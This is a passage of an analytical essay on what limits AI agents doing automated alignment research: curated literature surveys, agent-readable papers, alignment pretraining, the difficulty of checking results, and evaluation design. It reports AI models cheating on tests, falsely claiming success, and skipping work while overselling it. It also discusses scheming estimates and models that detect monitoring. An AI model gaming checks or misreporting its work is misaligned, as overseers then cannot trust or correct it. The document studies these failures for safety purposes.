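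Removing web access raised the score by 6.1 points, almost exactly as much as removing the forum lowered it. The increase is more likely due to chance than to any harm from web access, because each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the gaps in the table. Web access might still do some harm, since Onweller and colleagues found that longer searches produced worse citations. Given the variation between runs, the ablation is weak evidence that the survey and the forum help, and it can't provide a usable estimate of how much.

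The table also lacks the condition that matters most for curation, in which agents have the web but no survey. Comparing those agents with the full system would show what the survey adds to the raw literature. Sycophancy is a much-studied failure, so what the models had already memorised about it may also have reduced the survey's measured benefit.

Chen and colleagues also restricted the training methods that agents could use on the same task. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, closed only 4.5% of the gap over a whole run, even though they could build almost any training data. Unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. Allowing one more technique, which trains a model to match the word probabilities of another version of itself, raised the restricted agents' score to 18.7%. These were also single runs, but the differences are much larger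 than those in the table. A survey that introduced agents to a technique like this one could be very valuable, though it would help little if they already knew the technique.

### What the survey contained

Four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, called "librarians", compiled the survey before the search began. One covered general methods of safety training, one covered methods for the particular failure, one covered why the failure arises and how the usual measurements of it can mislead, and one looked for recent work in neighbouring areas. Each librarian checked the existing entries before adding new ones, and the research agents could add more during the run. AI systems therefore did all the curation, and the librarians were a weaker model than the research agents.

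Each entry is a short guide to reproducing a method. One agent working on sycophancy added an entry about two papers on how to stop a model losing its general abilities during fine-tuning. In simplified form, it contains:

- **Summary:** The model keeps more of its abilities if it trains on its own answers, with a version close to the original model as its teacher.
- **Why it works:** Models forget when they drift far from their original behaviour, and this kind of teacher limits the drift.
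- **Recipe:** Freeze a copy of the original model. Write pairs of prompts with and without pressure from a user. Let the model in training answer the pressured prompt, then move its word probabilities towards those of the frozen copy on the unpressured one. The entry also gives the learning rate and other settings.
- **When to use it:** In a model of about two billion parameters that is close to failing the ability checks, use a larger share of ordinary prompts.
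- **Sources:** Two papers and a technical report.

An abstract would usually leave out the recipe. Nobody preparing a general library could have written the advice on when to use the method, because it addresses a problem that came up during this search. This is an advantage of letting agents curate as they work. But an entry could misdescribe its source, and the published description of the survey mentions no check for this.

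### How the agents used what they read

Agents working on the same failure mostly settled on one published approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. They don't say whether agents without the survey converged less, so it could equally come from what Opus 4.8 learned in training.

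The agents did not follow the literature blindly. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation when that worked better. Settling on one approach may also be efficient, because a typical run reached about 80% of its final score in its first quarter, and teams that explored more widely did not score higher.

Chen and colleagues ran two more searches to see what agents would find further from the literature, using a language model to reject any proposal it rated unsurprising. On power seeking, the resulting method matched the usual search's method on the benchmarks and produced much safer behavior in simulated conversations. On sycophancy, the resulting method scored higher on the benchmarks but produced worse behavior in conversation, barely better than the untrained model's. A survey that directs agents only to established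 methods could make them miss something like the power-seeking result, but the evidence for this is limited to one success in two searches.

### Do agents need people to choose the direction?

Chen and colleagues launched one agent run from each of the 30 ideas that human researchers had proposed for the August study, and another 30 runs without a human idea. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully before they could change or drop it. Agents in both groups read the survey. The runs that started from a human idea did no better than the others.

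On jailbreaks, some teams received five different human ideas, one per agent. They tried a wider range of methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. Teams with no human idea finished with the highest average score, although the difference was within the margin of error.

In the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, giving agents a research direction seemed to help. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, loosely worded direction and compared them with nine agents that had none. The directed agents improved faster and finished with better results. The agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions.

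The experiments differed in how specific the guidance was. The August agents received complete methods, while the April agents received only areas to explore. While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues also tried giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and the results were much worse than with loose directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work, and agents wasted time on them instead of following early results.

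The problems also differed. Sycophancy and jailbreaks already have reasonably good published methods, so an agent can find a strong starting point by itself. In April, the published methods recovered only about a fifth of the performance gap, so searching widely was more valuable. The April agents also kept exploring different approaches, whereas the August teams lost their extra variety almost immediately.

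The April result may also have been luck, since Wen and colleagues compared only two teams. The August comparison used 60 runs and is much stronger evidence. My best explanation for both results, which still needs a test, is that loose directions help on problems where the known methods are weak, and detailed proposals add little where those methods are strong. Giving the August agents loose directions would be an easy way to check. If it is right, a curator could help a team of agents more with a list of neglected directions than with a set of finished proposals.

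### Searching a library or browsing it

Wen and colleagues also compared three ways of giving agents access to one another's findings. The first let agents search a remote database by keyword, and the second gave them a more flexible remote search tool. The third, which worked best, copied all the findings into each agent's own workspace, where the agent could read them freely.

Both remote versions depended on the agent asking for the right thing. Even with the more flexible tool, agents mostly wrote keyword-like queries. An agent that could browse came across findings it would not have known to search for. Gupta and Pruthi's study of duplicated ideas is evidence of the same weakness in keyword search.

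These were informal tests during development, and Wen and colleagues published no scores for them. The agents were also browsing a small collection of their own results. To browse the whole alignment literature, an agent would need a compact index such as Corm's database.

The shared findings also included failed attempts. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers tend to leave promising ideas that failed out of their published papers, while agents record every failure by default. They suggest using these logs as training data for later agents and as a searchable record that would save others from repeating the same mistakes.

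### Papers rewritten for AI readers

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested a format that replaces a paper with a folder of linked files, which an agent can open as needed. The folder contains the claims and what would refute them, the code with every setting explained, a tree of the decisions and dead ends, and the raw results.

There is a good case that ordinary papers leave out too much. Experts listed 8,921 things someone would need to know or do to reproduce 23 machine learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. In a separate collection of 24,008 agent runs on research engineering tasks, failed runs accounted for 90% of the money spent.

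With the new format, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 93.7% of 450 questions correctly, against 72.4% with the conventional paper and code. However, Liu and colleagues built the folders from extra material, including the experts' lists and logs of failed runs. On questions about failures, the scores were 81.4% and 15.7%, as expected given that the conventional version did not contain the answers. The fairest comparison uses 230 questions about results and methods in published papers, where the scores were 96.7% and 89.8%. Better organisation alone may therefore raise accuracy by about 7 points.

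Agents also reproduced more of the original experiments with the new format, scoring 64.4% against 57.4%, and the advantage was largest on the hardest tasks. But the graders used criteria from the same expert lists that had gone into the folders, so some of the gain may have come from telling agents what the graders would look for.

In one test, agents tried to improve on existing solutions to five engineering problems. Agents with the new format, including its record of failures, made useful progress sooner on all five than agents with conventional papers. On one programming task, the agent with the new format found a productive approach after 9 minutes, while the agent with the paper took 395 minutes. On another, the agent with the paper abandoned an approach that didn't work, then tried it again more than five hours later.

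The agents with the record of failures kept their early lead on only three of the five problems. On one of the other two, writing fast code for a graphics chip, the agent with the record stayed with a design that the record recommended. The agent without it noticed that it could compress the input data, which the record never mentioned, and finished ahead. When Liu and colleagues repeated those two problems with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents with the record finished ahead on both.

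These comparisons involve very few runs, but they suggest that records of past work help weaker models more and can hinder stronger ones. Liu and colleagues propose labelling each failure with the model that produced it, so that a more capable successor can identify which failed approaches to retry. This would be sensible for alignment too, where a method may fail on a small model and work on a large one.

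The format suits alignment literature less well. It removes hedges and connecting prose to save space, but the hedges in alignment papers are often essential. For example, the 20% figure for emergent misalignment needs the caveat that it came from selected questions. Liu and colleagues also tested only machine learning papers, and they acknowledge that theoretical work may not fit a format built around code and experiments.

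People also need to understand what agents read and write. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that experts may be unable to understand long agent records, and that relying mainly on these records could hinder human oversight. It supports keeping a readable report alongside the version for agents.

### Putting the literature into training

Developers can also supply literature by training a model on it, so that an agent doesn't have to search for it. Training can work better than giving a model documents to read, as it did for the cheap grader in Ye and Benton's study.

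However, training also changes how a model behaves. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a worry about "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model trained on many accounts of AI turning against people, which are common in alignment literature, may come to predict that behaviour from AI systems and then behave that way itself.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most material about AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. Each model then answered two sets of questions that asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the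 situations in only one of the sets.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI. The benefit also lasted through further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from bad examples did not last, and the model trained on them ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

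This is good evidence that text about AI can affect a model's behaviour, but weak evidence about the effect of alignment research in particular, because the filter also removed news, fiction and almost everything else about AI. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Geodesic Research, which ran the experiment, now wants to find out whether such effects last through the long reinforcement learning that companies use to make models more capable.

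The results don't suggest that researchers should stop writing about misalignment, since many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. It also seems possible to limit the effect of harmful descriptions. Young reports a later experiment in which a 120-billion-parameter model was given text saying that AI systems are misaligned only in a special mode, marked by a new symbol. The model's misalignment was largely confined to that mode.

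Developers may still want to keep some documents out of training. Detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, for example, could help a model tell when somebody is watching. A developer could leave these out and give them only to agents working on monitoring. This is a reason to maintain a separate library even if future models remember most of the literature.

### The missing experiment

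None of these studies compares raw alignment literature with a version that an expert has curated. A good test would give agents one of three libraries:

| Library | Contents |
|---|---|
| Raw | The original papers and posts on a topic, in a local folder |
| Machine-curated | The same folder, plus a survey written by other agents |
| Expert-curated | The same folder, plus a guide that a researcher spent a week writing |

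The agents would have no web access, because they could use it to find material their library lacked. The expert would use only documents in the folder, since a gain might otherwise come from the expert's unpublished knowledge instead of from better organisation. Agents with the raw folder should also receive extra computing time, equal to the time used to produce the machine-written survey, which they could use to take their own notes.

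The experiment should test a weaker and a stronger model on both outcome-gradable and fuzzy tasks. For example, the outcome-gradable task could be to reduce sycophancy on a hidden benchmark, and the fuzzy task could be to design an experiment that explains why sycophancy arises. Experts would grade the designs without knowing which library the agent had used, and other researchers should then run a sample of the experiments to check the grades against the results. The people and agents who curate the libraries must not see the benchmarks or the grading scheme. Some topics should depend on papers published after the models' training cut-off.

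The number of runs depends on how much results vary by chance. If *σ* is the standard deviation between repeated runs and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, each library needs about

*n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²*

runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Chen and colleagues give no standard deviation for their ablation, but 9 points is a plausible guess. To detect a difference of 6 points, each library would need 16 × (9 / 6)² = 36 runs.

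Nine topics, two models and two types of task give exactly 36 runs per library, or 108 in all. If grades on the fuzzy tasks vary by chance in about the same proportion, 108 runs would be enough to estimate the average effect of each library, but not to show reliably that curation helps one model more than the other. Detecting a 6-point difference between the two models' gains would take about four times as many runs, or 432.

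The smaller version looks affordable. At the August study's prices, model use for 54 runs on outcome-gradable tasks would cost about $52,000. Having two experts each spend an hour on each of 54 experimental designs would cost about $16,000 at $150 an hour, and nine weeks of expert curation would cost $54,000. The total is roughly $120,000, excluding the cost of GPUs, producing the designs, and running a sample of them.

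The experimenters should record scores throughout each run, because a library could speed up early progress without improving the final result, as the record of failures sometimes did for Liu and colleagues. They should also compare the gain from curation with the gain from giving the stronger model the raw folder. For a researcher deciding how to spend a week, the most useful comparison is between the expert's guide and the machine's survey. If the two work equally well, the researcher can leave curation to agents, however much it helps.

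## If the literature is not the main limit, what is?

Nobody has run that experiment yet, so something other than the literature may be holding AI systems back. This matters because a researcher who spends a week writing a reading guide can't spend it designing a benchmark or checking what agents have already produced. People who work on automating alignment suspect several different limits, and each leads to a different prediction.

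| Suspected limit | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Finishing the work | Useful output rises about as fast as agents' success rate on longer tasks |
| Trusting the results | Agents produce findings faster than people can come to rely on them |
| Knowing what to measure | Agents do well wherever someone supplies a good score, and poorly elsewhere |
| Effort | The same model does much better on hard-to-check work once its training rewards care |
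| Literature | The same model does much better once it receives documents it lacked |

Several of these can be true at once, and removing one limit may simply expose the next.

### Finishing the work

The simplest explanation is that agents still fail at too many ordinary research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often they succeed at tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October 2026 completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

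If agents were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would become 21%. The actual figure is 35%, perhaps because agents recover from some of their early mistakes or because researchers delegate long tasks only when they look suitable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better delegation could also explain part of the improvement.

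Execution is therefore a real limit, but October's agents already completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so agents that never failed would complete only about 2.2 times as many (1 divided by 0.46). The gains on longer projects could be much larger.

OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest use reached $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to get three months of access to the leading agents.

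Yet in interviews the researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", and a higher completion rate would not fix either problem. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The agents' judgement may therefore be improving too, at least in the research that companies care about most. These figures cover AI research in general at one company, so the rates for alignment work may differ.

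### Trusting the results

A finished task is useful only if people can rely on the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong at this point even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The argument has six steps:

1. Before developers release a new generation of agents, they need an estimate of the probability that it is scheming. The estimate has to be low, and it also has to be calibrated, so that of all the agents given a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% really are.
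2. Producing the estimate involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Agents that learn from such judgement will make mistakes that people don't notice.
4. These mistakes will be harder to find than the mistakes of human researchers.
5. Most sciences correct their errors over time, but an overoptimistic estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the error.
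6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and nobody has a proven way to train them to.

The second step applies only to some fuzzy tasks. It is hard to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one easily, so they can supervise a model that sorts pictures. They are much worse at deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a far more capable model. They also struggle to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

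Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose scheming starts out as likely as not, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers tell us nothing. The probability of scheming is then

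*0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051*,

or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Another hundred papers that assumed the same theory would hardly lower it, although each could be sound on its own terms.

People will probably find agents' errors harder to spot, for several reasons. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file *scheming_test.py* and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Copies of one model share the same training and may share the same blind spots, whereas separate groups of human researchers tend to make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. There may also be too many papers for people to read.

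The fifth step separates alignment from most other fields. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity, and the mistake did no great harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers of very capable AI would have the same chance to learn from their mistakes.

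For the last step, they consider two ways of training agents on work that people can't grade reliably. Developers could train an agent on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn the wrong lesson, and nobody could tell by looking at its designs. Alternatively, developers could split a hard judgement into parts that people can check, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Some parts would still require difficult judgement, and existing methods don't specify how to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

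### How strong is the argument about checking?

Current models already make the more obvious kinds of error. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and people can usually catch this sort of cheating.

An episode in mathematics is a better example of an error spreading. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The correction was quick, but mathematicians can check a proof line by line, which isn't possible for an estimate of whether a model is scheming.

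There is little direct evidence on how often alignment researchers would miss a flaw. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning and count how many flaws they catch. If they missed simple ones, there would be little reason to trust them with subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form.

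One reader who discussed the argument online doubted that people would be fooled for long, because people who delegate work to a less trusted party allow for that and change their minds less in response to the results. People will know that some AI-generated research is bad without knowing which, the reader argued, so millions of papers might shift their opinions only as much as thousands of human papers would. This is a guess, but if it is right, checking is a far tighter limit than execution, because a thousandfold loss of value leaves much more room for improvement than a completion rate of 46%.

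An engineer who verifies physical AI systems thought part of the problem was more manageable than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure which situations a test has covered and whether the system behaved well in each, which replaces one overall judgement with many smaller ones. The engineer conceded that this would not solve the problem of correlated evidence or help much with a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

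Another reader thought that framing the question was a more basic problem than combining the evidence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of mortgage debt using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Their models fitted the data, but a better method of combining the same evidence would not have helped, because the analysts had framed the question wrongly. Automated alignment research could fail in the same way if every agent works within one framework.

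A more ambitious plan would also face this difficulty. Many people hope AI systems will build a complete theory of alignment from the ground up, not just test the next model, and they may find the plan in the paper too modest. But people would still have to decide whether to believe the theory, and Bowkis and colleagues already worry about arguments that rest on concepts no human can follow.

### Knowing what to measure

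Wen and colleagues, who ran the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, think the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations. Their agents could raise a score much faster than people could, so it matters more to have a score worth raising. The August experiment fits this view, since agents that tried to improve results on a single benchmark for prompt injection or jailbreaks found methods that failed on other benchmarks.

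*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) comes to a similar conclusion. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to take over designing and running experiments fairly soon, because research on AI capabilities needs the same skills. Choosing what the experiments should measure is often the hardest part of the work and depends more on theory and judgement. If experiments become easy to run before that choice becomes easy to make, it becomes more important for people to specify good targets.

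Measurements from inside AI companies suggest that AI systems can make substantial progress when they have clear targets. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

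METR also tested work without clear targets. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it added longer and more open-ended tasks to the set it uses to track progress. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though their performance on tasks with checkable answers kept improving exponentially.

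This is some of the best evidence that evaluation design is a limit, because it comes from late 2026 and the judges build evaluations for a living. As with other tests based on expert opinion, the judges could be biased, since METR's staff could undervalue an approach unlike their own. The result also doesn't show the cause. The models may lack judgement, or they may lack knowledge that experienced evaluators seldom write down, in which case gaps in the literature would be part of the problem.

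Better scores would not remove the need for checking. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents start inventing measures as well as optimising them, a hidden flaw in one measure will pass into all the research that uses it.

### Effort

Ryan Greenblatt gives a different explanation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). In Greenblatt's experience, models "barely try at all" on work that is very hard to check, especially conceptual tasks and writing. On other large or difficult tasks they put in more work but oversell it. They skip the awkward parts, stop early and report that they have finished.

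Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small project based on reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". The model often skipped substantial parts without reporting it. When Greenblatt asks a model whether it has completed its instructions, it typically answers right away that it has not. In such cases the model has a paper to follow and can identify what it left out, so a better version of the paper would be unlikely to help.

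Having a second copy of the model review the work helps only partly. Greenblatt found that reviewers' ratings could be poorly related to real progress, because runs that cheated or exaggerated achieved less but looked better. Reviewers caught more cheating when Greenblatt told them exactly what kind to look for.

Greenblatt mainly blames training for the overselling and cheating. Companies reward models for work that looks good to a grader, and on hard-to-check tasks, producing such work is often easier than doing the task well. The lack of effort on very hard-to-check tasks probably has partly separate causes, which Greenblatt leaves fairly open. If effort is the main limit, a change in training should improve a model's alignment research even if it reads the same literature. Experiments on curation could also give misleading results, because a model that puts in little effort will gain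 little from any library.

This account calls for caution because it rests largely on one person's use of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in long unattended runs at the edge of what they could do. Both models are now several versions old, and Greenblatt already found Opus 4.6 better than 4.5 at finishing large tasks. It is also hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it won't do something or can't. An experimenter could find out by rewarding a model for careful work on a few conceptual topics and then testing it on others. A large improvement after a little training would suggest that the model already had the ability.

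Greenblatt expected rapid progress on the more visible problems, with about a 70% chance that they would shrink greatly within a year and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix them. Greenblatt was much less hopeful about tasks on which experts disagree and checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it, which include much of theoretical alignment research.

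### Different work, different limits

The suspected limits may conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt adds direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned rather than learning how alignment works in general.

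*Empirical research* has the best feedback, because the next experiment can often expose an agent's wrong explanation. The most likely limits are therefore agents' success rate on long tasks, computing power for experiments and the supply of good measures. Africa's moderate forecast is that by mid-2027 people will be able to delegate open-ended experimental machine learning work, but not a full cycle of research. Some experiments will stay expensive however good the agents become. For example, if ordinary training produced scheming models, researchers might have to train many large models from scratch to find out why.

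*Conceptual research* lacks such feedback, so judgement, effort and checking matter more. Carlsmith notes that people still disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is hard to say what an AI system should aim for. But Carlsmith doesn't think this has to delay the whole programme. If agents can automate empirical research first, they can run many experiments on methods for evaluating arguments, and people can then apply the best methods to conceptual work.

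The boundary between empirical and conceptual work is not sharp. One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress too. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different figures, so even a simple factual question required thinking about what the numbers meant. An agent that runs an experiment also has to decide what to plot and which patterns to mention. If all empirical work involves small judgements like these, the checking problem affects it too.

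*Direct alignment work* includes auditing the data and tasks a company uses to train a model, or monitoring the model during training. In the August trial, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8. Cotton-Barratt imagines that an AI system might eventually review each proposed change to itself and accept only those that make it more aligned. The main limit would then be trust in the initial system, because it would have to care about alignment and be honest with itself before it began, and more literature would do little to establish that.

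Cotton-Barratt's suggestions for speeding up each kind of work imply that documents could matter most for conceptual research. The suggestions there include selecting data for fine-tuning and getting more out of existing conceptual work, along with building benchmarks and better scaffolds. Cotton-Barratt sees no need to speed up the automation of empirical research, because companies will do that anyway.

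### The best case for the literature

One reason to think the literature is the main limit is that there is so little of it. Carlsmith lists scarce data as one reason a capable AI with no hidden aims might still fail to match the best human alignment researchers. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback. Carlsmith considers this a very serious problem and offers no clever answer to it.

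If a company could train a model to reliably imitate one outstanding researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, it could quickly get research of Bob's quality. But it would need enough of Bob's work to train on, and Bob's papers leave out most of it, including rejected experiments and suspicious results. The missing failures matter in particular, because Opus 5 ranked untried experiments much better with records that included failures.

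Some useful ideas may not exist in any form yet. Vladimir_Nesov's defence of long-term theoretical projects depends on this possibility, since an agent can't take up a research agenda that nobody has begun to describe. That is an argument for writing down new theory and not for tidying the archive, and the two call for different work:

| What is missing | Example | Could an agent supply it from published texts? |
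|---|---|---|
| Order | A database of summaries | Yes, agents already do this |
| Links between papers | A note connecting poisonous fish recipes with inoculation prompting | Sometimes, but seven models missed this one |
| Failed attempts | A training method that worked on only one model | No, but agents can log their own failures |
| Tacit knowledge | Why a researcher distrusted a promising result | Mostly not; someone has to record people at work |
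| New concepts | A definition of accepting correction that holds for far more capable systems | Only by doing the research |

The case for human effort is weakest in the first row and gets stronger further down. In the last row, though, the proposal means something different, because inventing the missing concept is alignment research. If that counts as improving the literature, then the literature is the bottleneck almost by definition. The distinctive and testable part of the case is in the rows between, where people know about failures or have tacit knowledge but haven't written it down.

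Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could test this. Researchers would collect the notes, code and meeting records of a project finished after the agents' training cut-off, then compare how well an agent and a person could continue the project. Withholding the meeting records and rough notes from half the agents would show how much they help.

Even if this material proves valuable, a library may not be the best place for it. Cotton-Barratt's suggestion is about fine-tuning data, and Carlsmith's concern is mainly about training examples and feedback. Ye and Benton's cheap grader gained more from training on detailed judgements than from a rubric based on them. It may therefore be worthwhile for people to record their reasoning for AI systems even if no agent ever looks it up.

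Better documents could also help the people who check the agents' work. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers. A second agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the new papers would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. Human reviewers would have much less to read, and developers could use the score to train agents to produce better condensed versions. However, the score would measure only how faithfully the new papers convey the original conclusions, so they could score well even if those conclusions were wrong.

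Curation also carries a risk, because if every agent starts from the same guide, the guide's mistakes become shared assumptions, and ten agreeing papers may provide little more evidence than one. Agents in the August experiment already converged strongly on a single published approach to sycophancy. A simple precaution would be to give some teams a different guide, or none, and see whether they reach the same conclusions.
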